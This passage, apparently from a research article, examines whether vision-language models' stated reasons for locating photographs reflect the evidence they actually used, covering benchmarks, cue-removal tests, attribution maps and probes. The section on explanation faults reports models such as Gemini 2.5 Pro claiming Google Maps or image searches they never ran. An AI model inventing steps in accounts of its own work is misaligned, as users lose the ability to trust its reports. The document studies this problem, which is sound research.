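| Paraphrase of the expert's own chain | 97.5 | 98.5 | 97.9 | – |
| Another expert | 55.1 | 65.4 | 56.7 | 90.0–97.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 | 43.7 | 77.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 44.1 | 43.4 | 91.2 |
| GPT-5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | 42.3 | 88.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.2 | 38.2 | 40.2 | 90.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion parameters) | 24.0 | 48.3 | 29.1 | 69.4 |
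| Llama 3.2 (11 billion parameters) | 22.3 | 36.9 | 24.0 | 58.4 |
| Language model told the place but not shown the image | 27.9 | 20.1 | 18.1 | – |
| Expert chain for a different scene | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 | – |

GPT-4.1 has the highest F1 of any model, but its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro is well within the margin of error. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country far more often than GPT-4.1 did, 91.2 percent of the time. The best expert was right 97.3 percent of the time. Among the large commercial models, then, the best at locating photographs are not the ones whose reasons look most like an expert's.

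Llama found the right country for 58 percent of the scenes, so it must have got useful information from the pictures. Yet its F1 was only six points higher than that of a language model that was given the city and country and made up the scenery, and its precision was lower. Llama was often wrong about the country, which would have lowered its score, but the result still suggests that its stated reasons left out much of the information it used.

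### What goes wrong in the explanations

*GeoRC* sorts the faults in the written reasons into four kinds and adds a fifth problem, missed details. Some of these problems are better evidence than others that an explanation is unfaithful.

The easiest mistake to understand is misattribution, where the feature is real but the model assigns it to too few countries. GPT-5 described a narrow country lane with no centre line and traffic on the right as a common type of road in France, but the scene was in Switzerland. This reasoning gets the geography wrong, but it could still be an accurate account of why GPT-5 guessed France.

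Hallucinations are details that the picture doesn't support. In a photograph of a scene in India, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a distant industrial complex as a particular sugar plant in Nag Hammadi, Egypt. Gemini may have mistaken another building for the plant and chosen Egypt because of it. If so, its explanation correctly described why it guessed Egypt, even though the plant wasn't in the picture.

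Some of the reasons a model gives are true but don't help locate the photograph, which *GeoRC* calls axiomatic irrelevance. For example, Llama's reasons for placing a photograph in Victoria, Australia, included a blue sky with white clouds and a well-maintained road.

A claim to have used a tool that the model did not have is the clearest evidence of an unfaithful explanation, because it describes a step that never happened. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country for a photograph of a Ukrainian village, but wrote that a Google Maps search had confirmed the street, although it had no access to any tools. Li and colleagues, who also gave their models no tools, report a similar answer about an American clinic. Gemini wrote that Google Maps and Street View showed "an exact match" in Valparaiso, Indiana, and rated its confidence 5 out of 5. The clinic was in Portage, about 13 km away.

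The reasoning of at least one family of models often includes searches that never took place. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) found them in about 40 percent of the summaries of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning on obscure factual questions, with web search switched off. On questions about images, which included 44 geolocation tasks, the Gemini models also made up reverse image searches. Piper's prompt for o3 included a warning about the same problem: "You tend to imagine you checked satellite imagery".

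Missed details, such as the dashed edge lines on Norwegian roads, are weaker evidence that an explanation is unfaithful, because leaving out a cue is unfaithful only if the model used it. If the vision encoder had already blurred the dashes away, an explanation that doesn't mention them is accurate on that point.

### Whether the model recognises the place first

Hays, who worked on *GeoRC*, thinks the models recognise the place first and find their reasons afterwards. In Georgia Tech's article on the project, he gives the example of a picture from Italy. He believes the model implicitly recognises Italy "for many reasons", then goes "hunting for evidence to support that". He thinks some of the evidence it reports is true and some is invented.

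His argument starts from the hallucinations. When a model invents a feature, the feature often fits the correct country. A nonexistent feature can't have led the model to that country, so the model must have picked the country first. Wrong guesses follow the same pattern, as with the Egyptian sugar plant. The language model that never saw the pictures shows how easy it is to produce reasons for a place already chosen, since it wrote a plausible list of evidence from the place's name alone.

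The argument is stronger for pure inventions than for misreadings. In the Ukrainian scene, Gemini wrote that faint, blurry lettering on a bus stop seemed to spell part of the name Zolotonosha, a city in central Ukraine. A first impression of Ukraine could have led Gemini to read the blur as that name, and this reading could then have strengthened the impression and contributed to the guess.

*GeoRC*'s prompt may also have encouraged models to justify their guesses after making them. The researchers asked each model to guess the country and city, and then to identify the evidence that led to the decision. They observe that the explanations often jump straight to the conclusion. Nothing a model writes after naming a country can have influenced its choice. Models that reason at length before replying may have weighed evidence earlier, but then the list in the reply is a second account of how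 they chose.

The reasoning a model writes before answering can change its answer. *Where on Earth?* describes a case in which GLM-4.5V, a Chinese VLM, correctly inferred the territory from the coastline, then rejected it for a reason that contradicted what it had just written. The reasoning led the model away from the right answer, so the text was not merely justifying a guess already made. *Geolocation with Real Human Gameplay Data* (2025) reports that a model guessed more accurately when it worked step by step through landmarks, surroundings and spatial relationships. Geo-R's accuracy also improved when it named the country and region first. These results are evidence that the written steps affect the guess, but they don't show that every clue mentioned in those steps contributes to it.

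The two accounts can be combined. A model may start with a strong impression formed from many weak cues, then strengthen or overturn that impression as it writes. Hays's phrase "for many reasons" fits the first step. If the impression comes from a hundred slight differences in colour, layout and texture, a list of five clues could not describe it faithfully, even if the model had full access to its own workings.

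Experts may also, to some extent, give reasons that they found only after guessing. A player who thinks of southern Ukraine at a glance and then notices the roofs will probably write about the roofs. *GeoRC* suggests that future reasoning chains could record the players' tacit knowledge and how they deliberate. Casapu found that writing his reasons down helped him "see why you're making the guesses that you do", which suggests that he didn't always know beforehand.

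### Why agreement with experts is not faithfulness

F1 measures how closely a model's stated reasons match an expert's. A model that located the South African scene from its gum trees, and truthfully reported this, would score zero against an expert who wrote only about the insulators. But a model that had memorised the road could score highly by reciting the facts about insulators. The paraphrased chains in the table score 98, even though the program that wrote them did not use any photographs.

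The experts agree with one another on only a little over half of what they write, although they nearly always name the right country, so different true evidence can evidently support the same answer. According to *GeoRC*, two correct explanations of one scene could even have nothing in common, though this is unlikely. A fair target for a model is therefore about 57, not 100, and even the remaining 13-point gap does not measure dishonesty.

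Most of that gap seems to come from clues that the stronger models leave out. When two experts are compared, either could serve as the reference, so their precision and recall are best averaged, which gives about 60 for both. Gemini 3 Pro falls 8 points short of this in precision and 22 in recall, and GPT-5 falls about 11 and 18 short. Their statements overlap with an expert's nearly as well as another expert's do, but they miss many of the expert's points. The vision encoder could be losing small details, or the models could be detecting the details but failing to interpret them. GPT-4.1 does not show this imbalance between precision and recall.

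Yang and Deng (2026), in *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models*, show that supplying expert knowledge can raise the agreement. They turned the reasoning of GeoGuessr champions into more than a thousand short rules, had a larger model revise them, and let a VLM look up seven relevant rules for each scene. The share of *GeoRC* scenes it placed within 200 km rose from 24.4 to 34.2 percent, and its F1 score rose from 56.9 to 60.3. Yang and Deng call the F1 score "reasoning faithfulness", but they did not test whether the rules the model cites changed its guesses. If the rules came partly from the same expert chains used for scoring, the model also had access to some of the expected answers.

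Their scores are probably not comparable with those in the table above. They give GeoCLIP an F1 of 48.9, higher than any model reached in *GeoRC*, although GeoCLIP only matches photographs to coordinates and doesn't write reasons.

### Landmark bias and rewards for citing evidence

A model's explanation can be faithful even when its reason is bad. For example, a model may guess Paris because it sees the copy of the Eiffel Tower in Las Vegas, and report that reason truthfully. *HoloGeo* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls it landmark bias when a model relies so heavily on a conspicuous object that it neglects the rest of the scene.

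They measure it by giving a VLM three versions of the photograph: the whole picture, the picture with the landmark masked, and the landmark alone. Let *y*ᵣ be the place the model names from the landmark alone and *y*ₜ the true place. With *P*₁ for the probabilities from the whole picture and *P*₂ for those from the masked one, the two measures are

$$\text{BI} = \log\frac{P_1(y_r)}{P_2(y_r)}, \qquad \text{BH} = \log\frac{P_2(y_t)}{P_2(y_r)} - \log\frac{P_1(y_t)}{P_1(y_r)}$$

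Bias intensity (BI) is positive if the landmark makes *y*ᵣ more likely. Bias harmfulness (BH) is positive if the landmark shifts the odds from the true place towards *y*ᵣ. Suppose the true place is Las Vegas and *y*ᵣ is Paris. With the tower masked, a model gives Las Vegas a probability of 0.4 and Paris 0.1. With the tower visible, it gives Las Vegas 0.2 and Paris 0.6. The landmark has made Paris six times as likely, so BI is positive. The odds have gone from 4 to 1 in favour of Las Vegas to 3 to 1 in favour of Paris, a twelvefold change, so BH is log 12, or about 2.5.

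Zhou and colleagues then collected 3,000 photographs on which both measures were high for a large open VLM. The best earlier specialised model they tested placed 23.6 percent of these within 25 km, and GPT-4o placed 30.5 percent. These figures don't measure how common landmark bias is, because the researchers chose photographs in which a landmark had misled a model. The calculation also requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

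Their remedy, HoloGeo, is a 7-billion-parameter VLM trained to cite several pieces of evidence. It first learns from examples in which other models analyse separate regions of a picture and then combine their analyses. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for locating the photograph correctly, for drawing boxes around the regions marked as relevant in the training data, and for reasoning that a second model judges to be consistent and not too dependent on one clue.

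HoloGeo placed 27.3 percent of the landmark photographs within 25 km, against 16.8 percent for the model it was built from. On the ordinary test set IM2GPS3k, the share rose from 27.9 to 38.5 percent. The gain was about ten points in both cases, so HoloGeo may be better at geolocation in general rather than less dependent on landmarks. Leaving out the reward for sound reasoning lowered its score on another test set from 47.3 to 46.0 percent, a difference of three photographs out of 237.

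As with Geo-R, none of these rewards depends on whether the cited evidence affected the answer. According to *GeoRC*, three VLMs wrote the training explanations for *Recognition through Reasoning* (2025). If those VLMs justified their guesses after the fact, a model trained on their explanations would learn to write the same kind of justification.

### Removing the cue that the model cites

The direct test is to remove the cited cue and see whether the guess moves. Let *g* be the original guess, *g*_cited the guess after an editor has painted out something the model cited, and *g*_control the guess after the removal of an equally large area that it didn't cite. If *d* is the distance between two guesses, then

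$$\Delta = \overline{d(g, g_{\text{cited}})} - \overline{d(g, g_{\text{control}})}$$

averaged over many photographs and repeated questions, should be clearly positive for a model whose explanations are faithful. The control matters because any edit can disturb a model, and because a model may answer differently when asked the same question twice.

*GeoCloak* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to protect photographs from being located, is the closest anyone has come to checking the reasons a model gives. The researchers had o3 list the cues in each of 172 photographs like those people post on social media. A program picked one cue per photograph and edited it in several ways, and o3 then tried to locate the edited versions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

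| Edit | Country | State | City | Street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7 | 72.4 | 28.6 | 13.4 |
| White patch over the cue | 95.5 | 67.0 | 25.4 | 9.8 |
| Cue removed and background filled in | 95.6 | 68.5 | 22.1 | 11.9 |
| Cue replaced by a less telling or misleading one | 75.9 | 46.6 | 15.4 | 9.3 |
| Misleading cue added | 71.4 | 42.7 | 13.2 | 4.9 |

Removing a cue that o3 had named lowered city accuracy by only 6.5 points, or about eleven photographs. Some of that drop may be chance, since adding random noise to the whole picture raised city accuracy by four points. This seems to support Hays, because o3 mostly found the same places without the cues it had named.

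The way the program chose the cue weakens that conclusion. It scored each cue as 0.8(1 − *v*) + 0.2*r*, where *v* is the share of the picture that the cue covers and *r* is o3's estimate of its relevance, from 0 to 1. A sign that covers 1 percent of the picture and has a relevance of 0.2 scores 0.83, while a row of buildings that covers 30 percent and has a relevance of 1 scores 0.76. In many pictures the program may therefore have removed a cue to which o3 had given a low relevance score.

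A model can also use other cues when one is removed. In one example, o3 located a shopping street in Columbus, Ohio, chiefly from its Tiffany and Gucci shopfronts. When the Tiffany shopfront was removed, o3 gave the same location but cited other cues. Xu and colleagues describe this as the model reweighting the remaining cues. It could equally mean that o3 had recognised the street as a whole and then cited new cues to support its answer. Removing one cue can't show which explanation is right. The same problem would arise with a photograph of Riga in Li and colleagues' collection, where Gemini 2.5 Pro cited two Latvian words on the buildings, because painting out either word would leave the other. Testing the model's reasons would require removing all the cited cues together and comparing the result with that of removing the same number of uncited cues.

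Adding false evidence had a much larger effect. When the editor put a plaque honouring José Martí, the Cuban national hero, into the Columbus picture, o3 moved its guess to Coral Gables, Florida, and cited the plaque. This shows that o3 can report a sign that changed its answer, but not how it had identified Columbus.

Text is the only kind of cue whose removal has had a large effect. Li and colleagues masked all the visible writing in their street scenes, including shop names and number plates. o3's city accuracy fell from 46.6 to 24.0 percent, and its median error rose from 3.7 to 187 km. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 48.8 to 21.0 percent. In a set of American places, many of them indoors or showing chain stores, accuracy fell by only about 7 points. The models' frequent mentions of signs are therefore justified on average, but these results don't establish that a particular sign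 mattered in a particular picture.

Li and colleagues didn't compare this with masking an equal area elsewhere. *What Does CLIP Learn for Regional Geolocalization?* (2026) did include such a control. It removed text, vehicles, vegetation and sky from pictures, and compared each removal with a random mask of the same number of pixels. It still interprets its results as sensitivity to these particular edits, not as proof of what caused the predictions. It didn't remove roads or buildings because painting them out could change the scene's geometry. CLIP doesn't write reasons for its guesses, but the same control would work for a model that does.

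A tester can also give a model a hint and measure how it affects the answer. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *GeoContext*, told five VLMs that a city photograph was taken near a named place. The hint was true, but the place was up to 6 km from the actual location. For pictures with few clues, the median error equaled the distance between the two, so the models typically just repeated the hint. For clearer pictures, the error was between 0.24 and 0.69 of that distance. Making the models fill in a checklist of evidence did not improve their answers in either case. In a related task, the models judged whether a photograph came from within 150 m of a claimed place. When they wrongly accepted a claim, they gave a confidence of at least 0.8 in 84 percent of cases. The hint method would suit a test of faithfulness, because the tester knows that the hint affected the answer and can check whether the model's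 written reasons mention it.

All these tests start from what the model writes, so they can miss any cue it doesn't mention. Deletion tests such as those in *Object-Level Explanations for Image Geolocation Models* (2026) avoid this by using an attribution map, which shows the pixels that most affected the prediction, to choose which regions to delete.

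## Tracing a guess to image regions and internal features

Researchers have two main ways to look for a model's evidence without relying on anything it writes. Attribution maps estimate which regions of the image influenced the guess, and probes test what information about the location the model's embeddings contain. Both usually require the model's weights, so outsiders can apply them to open encoders such as CLIP but not to o3 or Gemini. For those closed models, outsiders can only change the photograph and compare the answers.

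### How Grad-CAM draws an attribution map

Grad-CAM, a 2017 method, suits convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture and record how strongly each filter responds at each position. ResNet-50, a common network of this type, turns a 224-by-224-pixel picture into 2,048 feature maps, each a 7-by-7 grid. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the response of map *k* in row *i* and column *j*, and let $y^c$ be the score for country *c* before the network converts scores into probabilities.

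Grad-CAM first calculates how much the country's score would change if each response rose slightly. It averages these slopes over the *Z* = 49 cells, which gives each feature map a single weight:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the feature maps using these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

$$M^c_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

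The last step enlarges this coarse grid to the size of the photograph.

Suppose one feature map responds to orange soil and has a weight of 0.8 for India, and another responds to white guard rails and has a weight of −0.5. A cell with responses of 3 and 1 gets a total of 1.9. A cell with responses of 0 and 2 gets −1, which becomes 0. The map for India therefore doesn't show the guard rail in that second cell, although it counted against India. The guard rail may appear in the map for Japan, so drawing a map for each plausible country is useful.

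For ResNet-50 the totals have an exact meaning. The network averages each feature map over its cells and multiplies the average by a weight $w^c_k$, so the score is

$$y^c = b_c + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

The Grad-CAM weight is $w^c_k/Z$. Before Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero, each cell's total is its contribution to the score, and the 49 totals add up to the score minus the constant $b_c$.

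But each cell covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, which is much larger than a distant bollard. Its value can also depend on pixels outside that square, in principle from anywhere in the picture, because each layer of filters draws on a wider area than the layer before. A bright patch over a grass verge therefore shows where in the grid the evidence ended up, but some of the pixels that produced it may lie elsewhere in the picture.

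### Checking a map by deletion and insertion

A map can look convincing and still be wrong about what mattered. A deletion test covers the highlighted regions and measures how far accuracy falls. An insertion test covers everything else and measures how much accuracy survives. If *m* is 1 inside the highlighted regions and 0 outside them, and *g* is a plain filling, the two altered pictures are

$$x_{\text{del}} = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot g, \qquad x_{\text{ins}} = m\odot x + (1-m)\odot g$$

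where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. As with any edit, the results mean little without a comparison with random regions of the same size.

*Object-Level Explanations for Image Geolocation Models* applies both tests to a ResNet-50 that tells France, India and Japan apart. The researchers trained it on 100,000 street-level pictures from the photo platform Mapillary, a third from each country. It identified the right country for 87.4 percent of the test pictures, compared with the third expected from random guessing. For another 600 pictures, they drew attribution maps and kept the pixels with the highest values. They then used a segmentation model, which outlines objects, to divide the highlighted areas into pieces such as a car or a sign.

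Each piece's score was the geometric mean of three numbers: the share of the piece that overlaps the highlighted pixels, its average value on the map, and the value at its centre. One low number can greatly reduce the score. A piece with values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 scores 0.69, but if the centre value is 0.01, it scores only 0.18. This penalises bent or hollow objects, such as a curving guard rail whose geometric centre lies on the road beside it. The researchers dropped low-scoring pieces and near-duplicates, then drew a slightly padded rectangle around each of the rest.

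Hiding these rectangles lowered accuracy more than hiding random ones of similar size and coverage, and keeping only these rectangles preserved more accuracy than keeping only random ones. This held for every combination of attribution method and segmentation model tested. The rectangles contained vehicles, walls, street signs and road markings, much like the things a GeoGuessr player would look at.

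The maps evidently point to more useful parts of the picture than chance would. But random rectangles are easy to beat because they often land on empty sky or tarmac. Rectangles around randomly chosen objects would be a harder test. The three countries also look very different, so telling them apart hardly required subtle cues. The comparison between segmentation models is less informative. SAM2 did poorly in the deletion test, possibly because it found few pieces and so covered less of the picture. SAM3, which the researchers prompted with about 200 concepts from a GeoGuessr guidebook, found many more pieces and did better.

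### Which parts of a scene the maps pick out

Earlier work had already combined attribution maps with labelled scenery on a larger scale. Theiner, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2021), in *Interpretable Semantic Photo Geolocation*, studied a geocell classifier on 25,600 Flickr photographs. For their maps they used Integrated Gradients, which fades the picture in from a blank image and adds up each pixel's effect on the score along the way. A segmentation model labelled every pixel with one of 150 classes, such as sky or road. They then defined the concept influence of a class *s* as

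$$\text{CI}(s) = \frac{\text{share of the 1,000 most important pixels that lie in } s}{\text{share of the picture that } s \text{ covers}}$$

If the sky covers 40 percent of a picture and contains 520 of the 1,000 important pixels, its influence is 0.52/0.40, or 1.3. A class would have an influence of about 1 if the important pixels were scattered evenly. The table gives medians for photographs grouped by how far the model's guess was from the true location.

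| Class | Error under 25 km | 25–750 km | 750–2,500 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 1.29 | 1.38 | 1.15 |
| Building | 1.13 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| Mountain | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| Person | 0.79 | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Grass | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Road | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Sky may have scored highly because the model used the outlines of buildings and peaks, and some of those pixels fell just on the sky's side of the boundary. Theiner and colleagues thought this more likely than the model using haze or the colour of the light. When they widened every class by three pixels, the score for mountains in the most accurate group rose by 0.44, for towers by 0.34 and for sky by 0.16. Gains on both sides of the boundary fit their explanation. But gradient-based methods tend to highlight edges anyway, so it would help to know whether an untrained network produces the same pattern.

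Roads scored very low, although expert players get a lot from road lines. The method could hardly have detected such cues. Theiner and colleagues ignored any class that covered less than 5 percent of the picture, about 2,500 pixels at the size the network receives, which excluded most bollards, poles and signs. Painted lines count as part of the road, so a few important pixels on a line are grouped with a large area of unimportant tarmac. Taking the median also hides a cue that is decisive in only one photograph in ten. Flickr users also photograph roads less often than Google's cars do.

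Attention maps are a popular alternative for CLIP and other transformers, networks in which each patch of the picture draws information from the others. Syukron, Ekaputra and Widhianingsih (2026) used them in *GeoSEAN* to explain a classifier that chooses among 11 South-East Asian countries and is right for 85.9 percent of its test pictures. They multiplied the attention weights from layer to layer to find which patches contributed most to the final embedding, then compared each detected object's share of the attention with its share of the picture's area.

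The ratios were all close to 1: 0.88 for people and for motorcycles, 0.93 for cars and 1.02 for umbrellas. Syukron and colleagues suggest that the model relies on combinations of objects and on properties of the whole scene, such as how densely signs fill a street. They may be right, but a map unrelated to the guess would also give ratios near 1. Their attention map comes from the encoder alone, so it would look the same whichever country the classifier chose. They do not treat the overlaps as causal evidence, because the overlaps depend on how well the detector finds objects and how closely its boxes fit them, and because the map lines up only approximately with the picture.

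### What a highlighted region leaves open

Deletion tests use altered pictures unlike any in the network's training data. If accuracy falls after a grey rectangle covers a shopfront, the network may have been relying on the shopfront, or it may have processed the rectangle as a blank wall. Comparing the result with randomly placed rectangles only partly controls for this, because a rectangle over the middle of a car looks less natural than one over the sky. Filling the covered area with plausible background, as Xu and colleagues did for o3, looks more natural but may introduce new cues.

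Researchers can also train a network on the altered pictures. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2017) did something similar in *An Analysis of Human-Centered Geolocation*, using photographs of people from 12 cities. On pictures from the fashion site Chictopia, their network chose the right city 40.8 percent of the time from the whole picture and 35.0 percent of the time from the person alone, compared with 8.3 percent for random guessing. People who took the same test scored 11.6 percent, and four who could consult labelled training pictures scored 23.9 percent. Because Wang and colleagues cropped every picture in the collection, the test crops resembled the network's training images. But the result shows only what a network can learn from the crops. A network trained on whole pictures might have relied mainly on the background.

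Their study also shows that the parts of an image a network responds to can be a misleading guide to the parts its accuracy depends on. They examined the last layer of filters in a network trained on a related collection of fashion photographs. About 60 of the 256 filters responded mainly to the person, and more than half responded mainly to the background. Yet cropping out the background lowered accuracy on that collection only from 39.2 to 35.2 percent.

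A heat map over a coat does not show that the network learned each city's fashions. When Wang and colleagues raised the number of cities from 12 to 164, accuracy barely fell, to 38.3 percent, and they noticed that the pictures from smaller places came from few users. A network could do well on those pictures by recognising a particular person or wardrobe, and the heat map would look the same.

Evidence spread over the whole frame is harder to trace, because a map has no particular location to highlight. Suppose a slight colour cast adds 2 to a country's score, evenly over the 49 cells, and a road sign adds 0.5 in one cell. The cast contributes four times as much as the sign, but only 0.04 per cell, so the sign's cell is about 13 times as bright as any other. A deletion test would seem to confirm that the sign matters most, because covering it lowers the score far more than covering a random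 cell. An insertion test would not reveal the cast either, since the crops that remain have the same tint. The results for France, India and Japan are therefore compatible with a network that gets much of its accuracy from the general look of the pictures.

An attention map also shows which part of an image the network used, but not which feature of that part. If the map highlights the road, the network may be using the yellow line, the coarseness of the tarmac, its colour, or blur from the camera. In the collection used in *GeoSEAN*, for example, 449 of the 500 pictures of Singapore came from a GeoGuessr-style source, but none of the 300 from Brunei did. A classifier could partly tell the two countries apart by how pictures from that source look, and its attention map might still highlight roads and shopfronts.

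To find out which property matters, a tester has to change one property and leave the rest alone, for example by repainting the line white or shifting the colour of the tarmac while keeping its texture. This takes more work than covering a rectangle, but the result is more useful. For a cue that people overlook, the difficult part is thinking of the property to test.

### Reading location out of an embedding

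Probes avoid some of these problems because they use complete photographs and don't need the evidence to be in one place. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes the embeddings of many photographs with known locations and finds the weights that best predict the coordinates from them. If each row of *A* is one photograph's embedding and each row of *Y* is its latitude and longitude, the probe's weights are

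$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W\ \lVert Y - AW\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, so that a probe with thousands of them does not simply fit the quirks of its training pictures. The tester then applies the probe to other photographs and calculates

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y-\hat{y})^2}{\sum (y-\bar{y})^2}$$

The encoder stays unchanged, and the probe is deliberately simple. If a weighted sum of the encoder's features is enough to recover the location, most of the processing needed to find it happened in the encoder. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always answers with the average coordinates scores 0.

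*Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* reports such probes for encoders trained only on images and for models trained on images with text. The researchers sorted Flickr photographs into 40 groups by content, such as streets, food or birds, and took 5,000 from each. They added 5,000 pictures of landmarks. To limit the dominance of Europe and North America, they allowed at most five pictures per map cell within a group. These are the average scores over all the groups, at each model's best layer:

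| Model | Trained with text | Average R² |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-MAE-large | no | 0.05 |
| ViT-large | no | 0.15 |
| DINOv2-giant | no | 0.26 |
| CLIP-base | yes | 0.28 |
| Web-SSL DINO-7B | no | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | yes | 0.40 |
| Gemma 3 12B | yes | 0.44 |
| CLIP-large | yes | 0.48 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | yes | 0.51 |

None of these models was trained to geolocate photographs. An encoder that learns to match pictures with captions apparently also learns a lot about places, perhaps because captions so often name them.

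The models also differ in the pictures they learned from, so the researchers compared some trained on the same collection. On landmarks, an encoder with 300 million parameters trained with captions scored 0.70. An image-only encoder of the same size scored 0.26, and one with 7 billion parameters scored 0.56. The captioned encoder had processed more examples than either image-only encoder, which may explain part of its lead over the smaller one. But the larger one had used more total computing power than the captioned encoder and still scored lower, so the captions probably matter.

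The scores vary greatly with what the picture shows. The 7-billion-parameter image-only encoder scored 0.69 on streets and 0.06 on objects. CLIP-large scored 0.16 on objects, so even those pictures contain some information about where they were taken. That information may come from a product sold in only a few countries, a habit of the photographer, or a trace of the camera. A tester can look for a camera trace by training a probe to predict the camera model instead of the place.

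A probe with a good R² can still make imprecise guesses. The probe for CLIP-large had a median error of 1,092 km on landmarks overall and 8,152 km on those in South America. About two thirds of the landmark pictures came from Europe, so training favours weights that are accurate there. The probe also has the averaging problem of direct regression, because it predicts degrees. A probe that chooses among regions can extract more location information. The simplest version of PIGEON that Haas and colleagues tested was in effect such a probe, with a single linear layer on an unmodified CLIP encoder. It identified the right country for 72 percent of Street View locations.

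Vision-language models can lose location information before they produce an answer. Without a written question, the probe's scores stopped rising in the language layers, and in Gemma they eventually fell below zero. When the researchers asked for the latitude and longitude, the scores stayed much higher, and Qwen's reached 0.88 on landmarks. Replacing the question with random words did not produce this gain, so the question itself seems to make the model carry the information forward. However, at the last position before the answer, the model may already have computed its coordinates, and the probe could be detecting those instead of the evidence for them.

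### Named concepts and sparse features

A probe for latitude does not say which cues the latitude came from. Some researchers have therefore tried to break the embeddings down into parts with names. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Geo-localization*, rebuilt GeoCLIP, the model that matches photographs to coordinates, so that photographs and places each have a score for concepts such as "mangrove" or "cathedral". The training compares the two lists, so that the match between a photograph and a place is

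$$\sum_j z^{\text{photo}}_j\, z^{\text{place}}_j$$

with one term per concept. When both models had the same reduced training data, this version placed 13.2 percent of test photographs within 1 km, compared with 10.8 percent for ordinary GeoCLIP. Breaking the match into concepts therefore did not cost any accuracy.

It is less certain that the concept names mean what they appear to mean. Each concept starts as CLIP's embedding of the word, but training can then shift it to improve the match. Training does not check that a photograph with a high "eucalyptus" score contains a eucalyptus. Among photographs located to within 25 km, "sombrero" and "mangrove" were two of the eight concepts with the highest median scores, although presumably few of the pictures showed either. Some names did keep their meaning. Across American states, the model's "forest" scores for locations correlated with actual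 forest cover at 0.65, up from 0.35 for ordinary GeoCLIP. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a high score does not directly show that a concept influenced the guess. Their design makes this easy to test, because one can set a single concept's term to zero and see whether the guess changes.

Sparse autoencoders look for parts without a prepared list of names. They are small networks that rewrite an embedding as a much sparser list, in which only a few numbers differ from zero, and then rebuild the embedding from that list:

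$$z = S(W_{\text{enc}}\, e + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b$$

Here *e* is the embedding and *S* sets all but the strongest entries to zero. Because each input can use only a few entries, training tends to make each entry represent something that recurs in the data. A researcher then looks at the inputs that activate an entry most and tries to name what it represents.

Betti, Ricke and colleagues (2026) applied this in *What's in an Earth Embedding?* to three networks that turn coordinates into embeddings, including GeoCLIP's location encoder. In one of the other two, they found features for Amazon rainforest and Australian desert, and one that responded in the Middle East to both a wedding canopy and a dance scene. GeoCLIP's location embeddings were the hardest to break down. The sparse lists captured only about half of their variation across the world's land, and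 about two thirds in places that people often photograph. These encoders take coordinates as input, so the features show what a network associates with a place, not what it detects in a photograph. Some of the most consistent features responded to artefacts around Greenland in the satellite images, which exposed a fault in the data. A similar search of a photo encoder might reveal unexpected cues.

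A feature that looks meaningful may not reflect anything the autoencoder learned. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) used embeddings of satellite pixels to compare ordinary sparse autoencoders with one whose decoder kept random, untrained weights. Each feature in the ordinary autoencoders matched far fewer kinds of land cover than the embedding's raw numbers did, which is usually taken as a sign of clear meaning, but the same was true of the random one. The trained autoencoders did much better only at rebuilding the embedding, leaving an eighth as much variation unexplained. Anyone who claims to have found a "red soil feature" in a geolocation model would therefore need to show that an autoencoder with a random decoder doesn't produce an equally good one.

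### From information present to information used

Everything a probe or an autoencoder finds is present in the embedding, but the model may ignore it. For a geocell classifier, one can calculate the difference. Suppose a probe reads the side of the road people drive on from a direction *u* of length 1 in the space of embeddings. Taking that direction out of the embedding *f* leaves *f* − (*u* · *f*)*u*, and the log odds between two cells A and B change by

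$$\Delta \log\frac{p_A}{p_B} = -(u\cdot f)\,(w_A - w_B)\cdot u$$

If *u* · *f* is 2 and the cells' weights differ by 0.7 along *u*, the log odds of A fall by 1.4, which cuts the odds to about a quarter of their previous value. If the weights do not differ along *u*, the guess stays the same however accurately the probe predicts the driving side, so the probe's results alone cannot show which case applies.

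To trace a guess to features deeper inside a network, one has to change the internal numbers, run the remaining layers and look at the output. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* describes an attempt with a small Qwen model. The researchers took the numbers that mattered most to the location probe and replaced them with those from a picture of another landmark. They wanted the model to still name the original landmark but place it somewhere else. In one case this worked, and the model placed Egypt's Step Pyramid in Rome.

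Across 208 pairs of pictures, it rarely worked so cleanly. When the researchers replaced 60 percent of the numbers, the model gave the new location in 78 percent of cases, but it gave both the new location and the original name in only 11 percent. When they replaced the same share at random, the rates were 41 and 6 percent. The gap between 78 and 41 percent is good evidence that the model uses the numbers the probe singled out. But those numbers clearly hold more than location, because the name usually disappeared too. The counts may be somewhat low because the researchers required an exact match, so a typing error counted as a failure.

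Removing or swapping a direction has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Countries that drive on the left often share other features of road design, so a direction that predicts the driving side probably also encodes some of those features. Any of them could cause a change in the guess.

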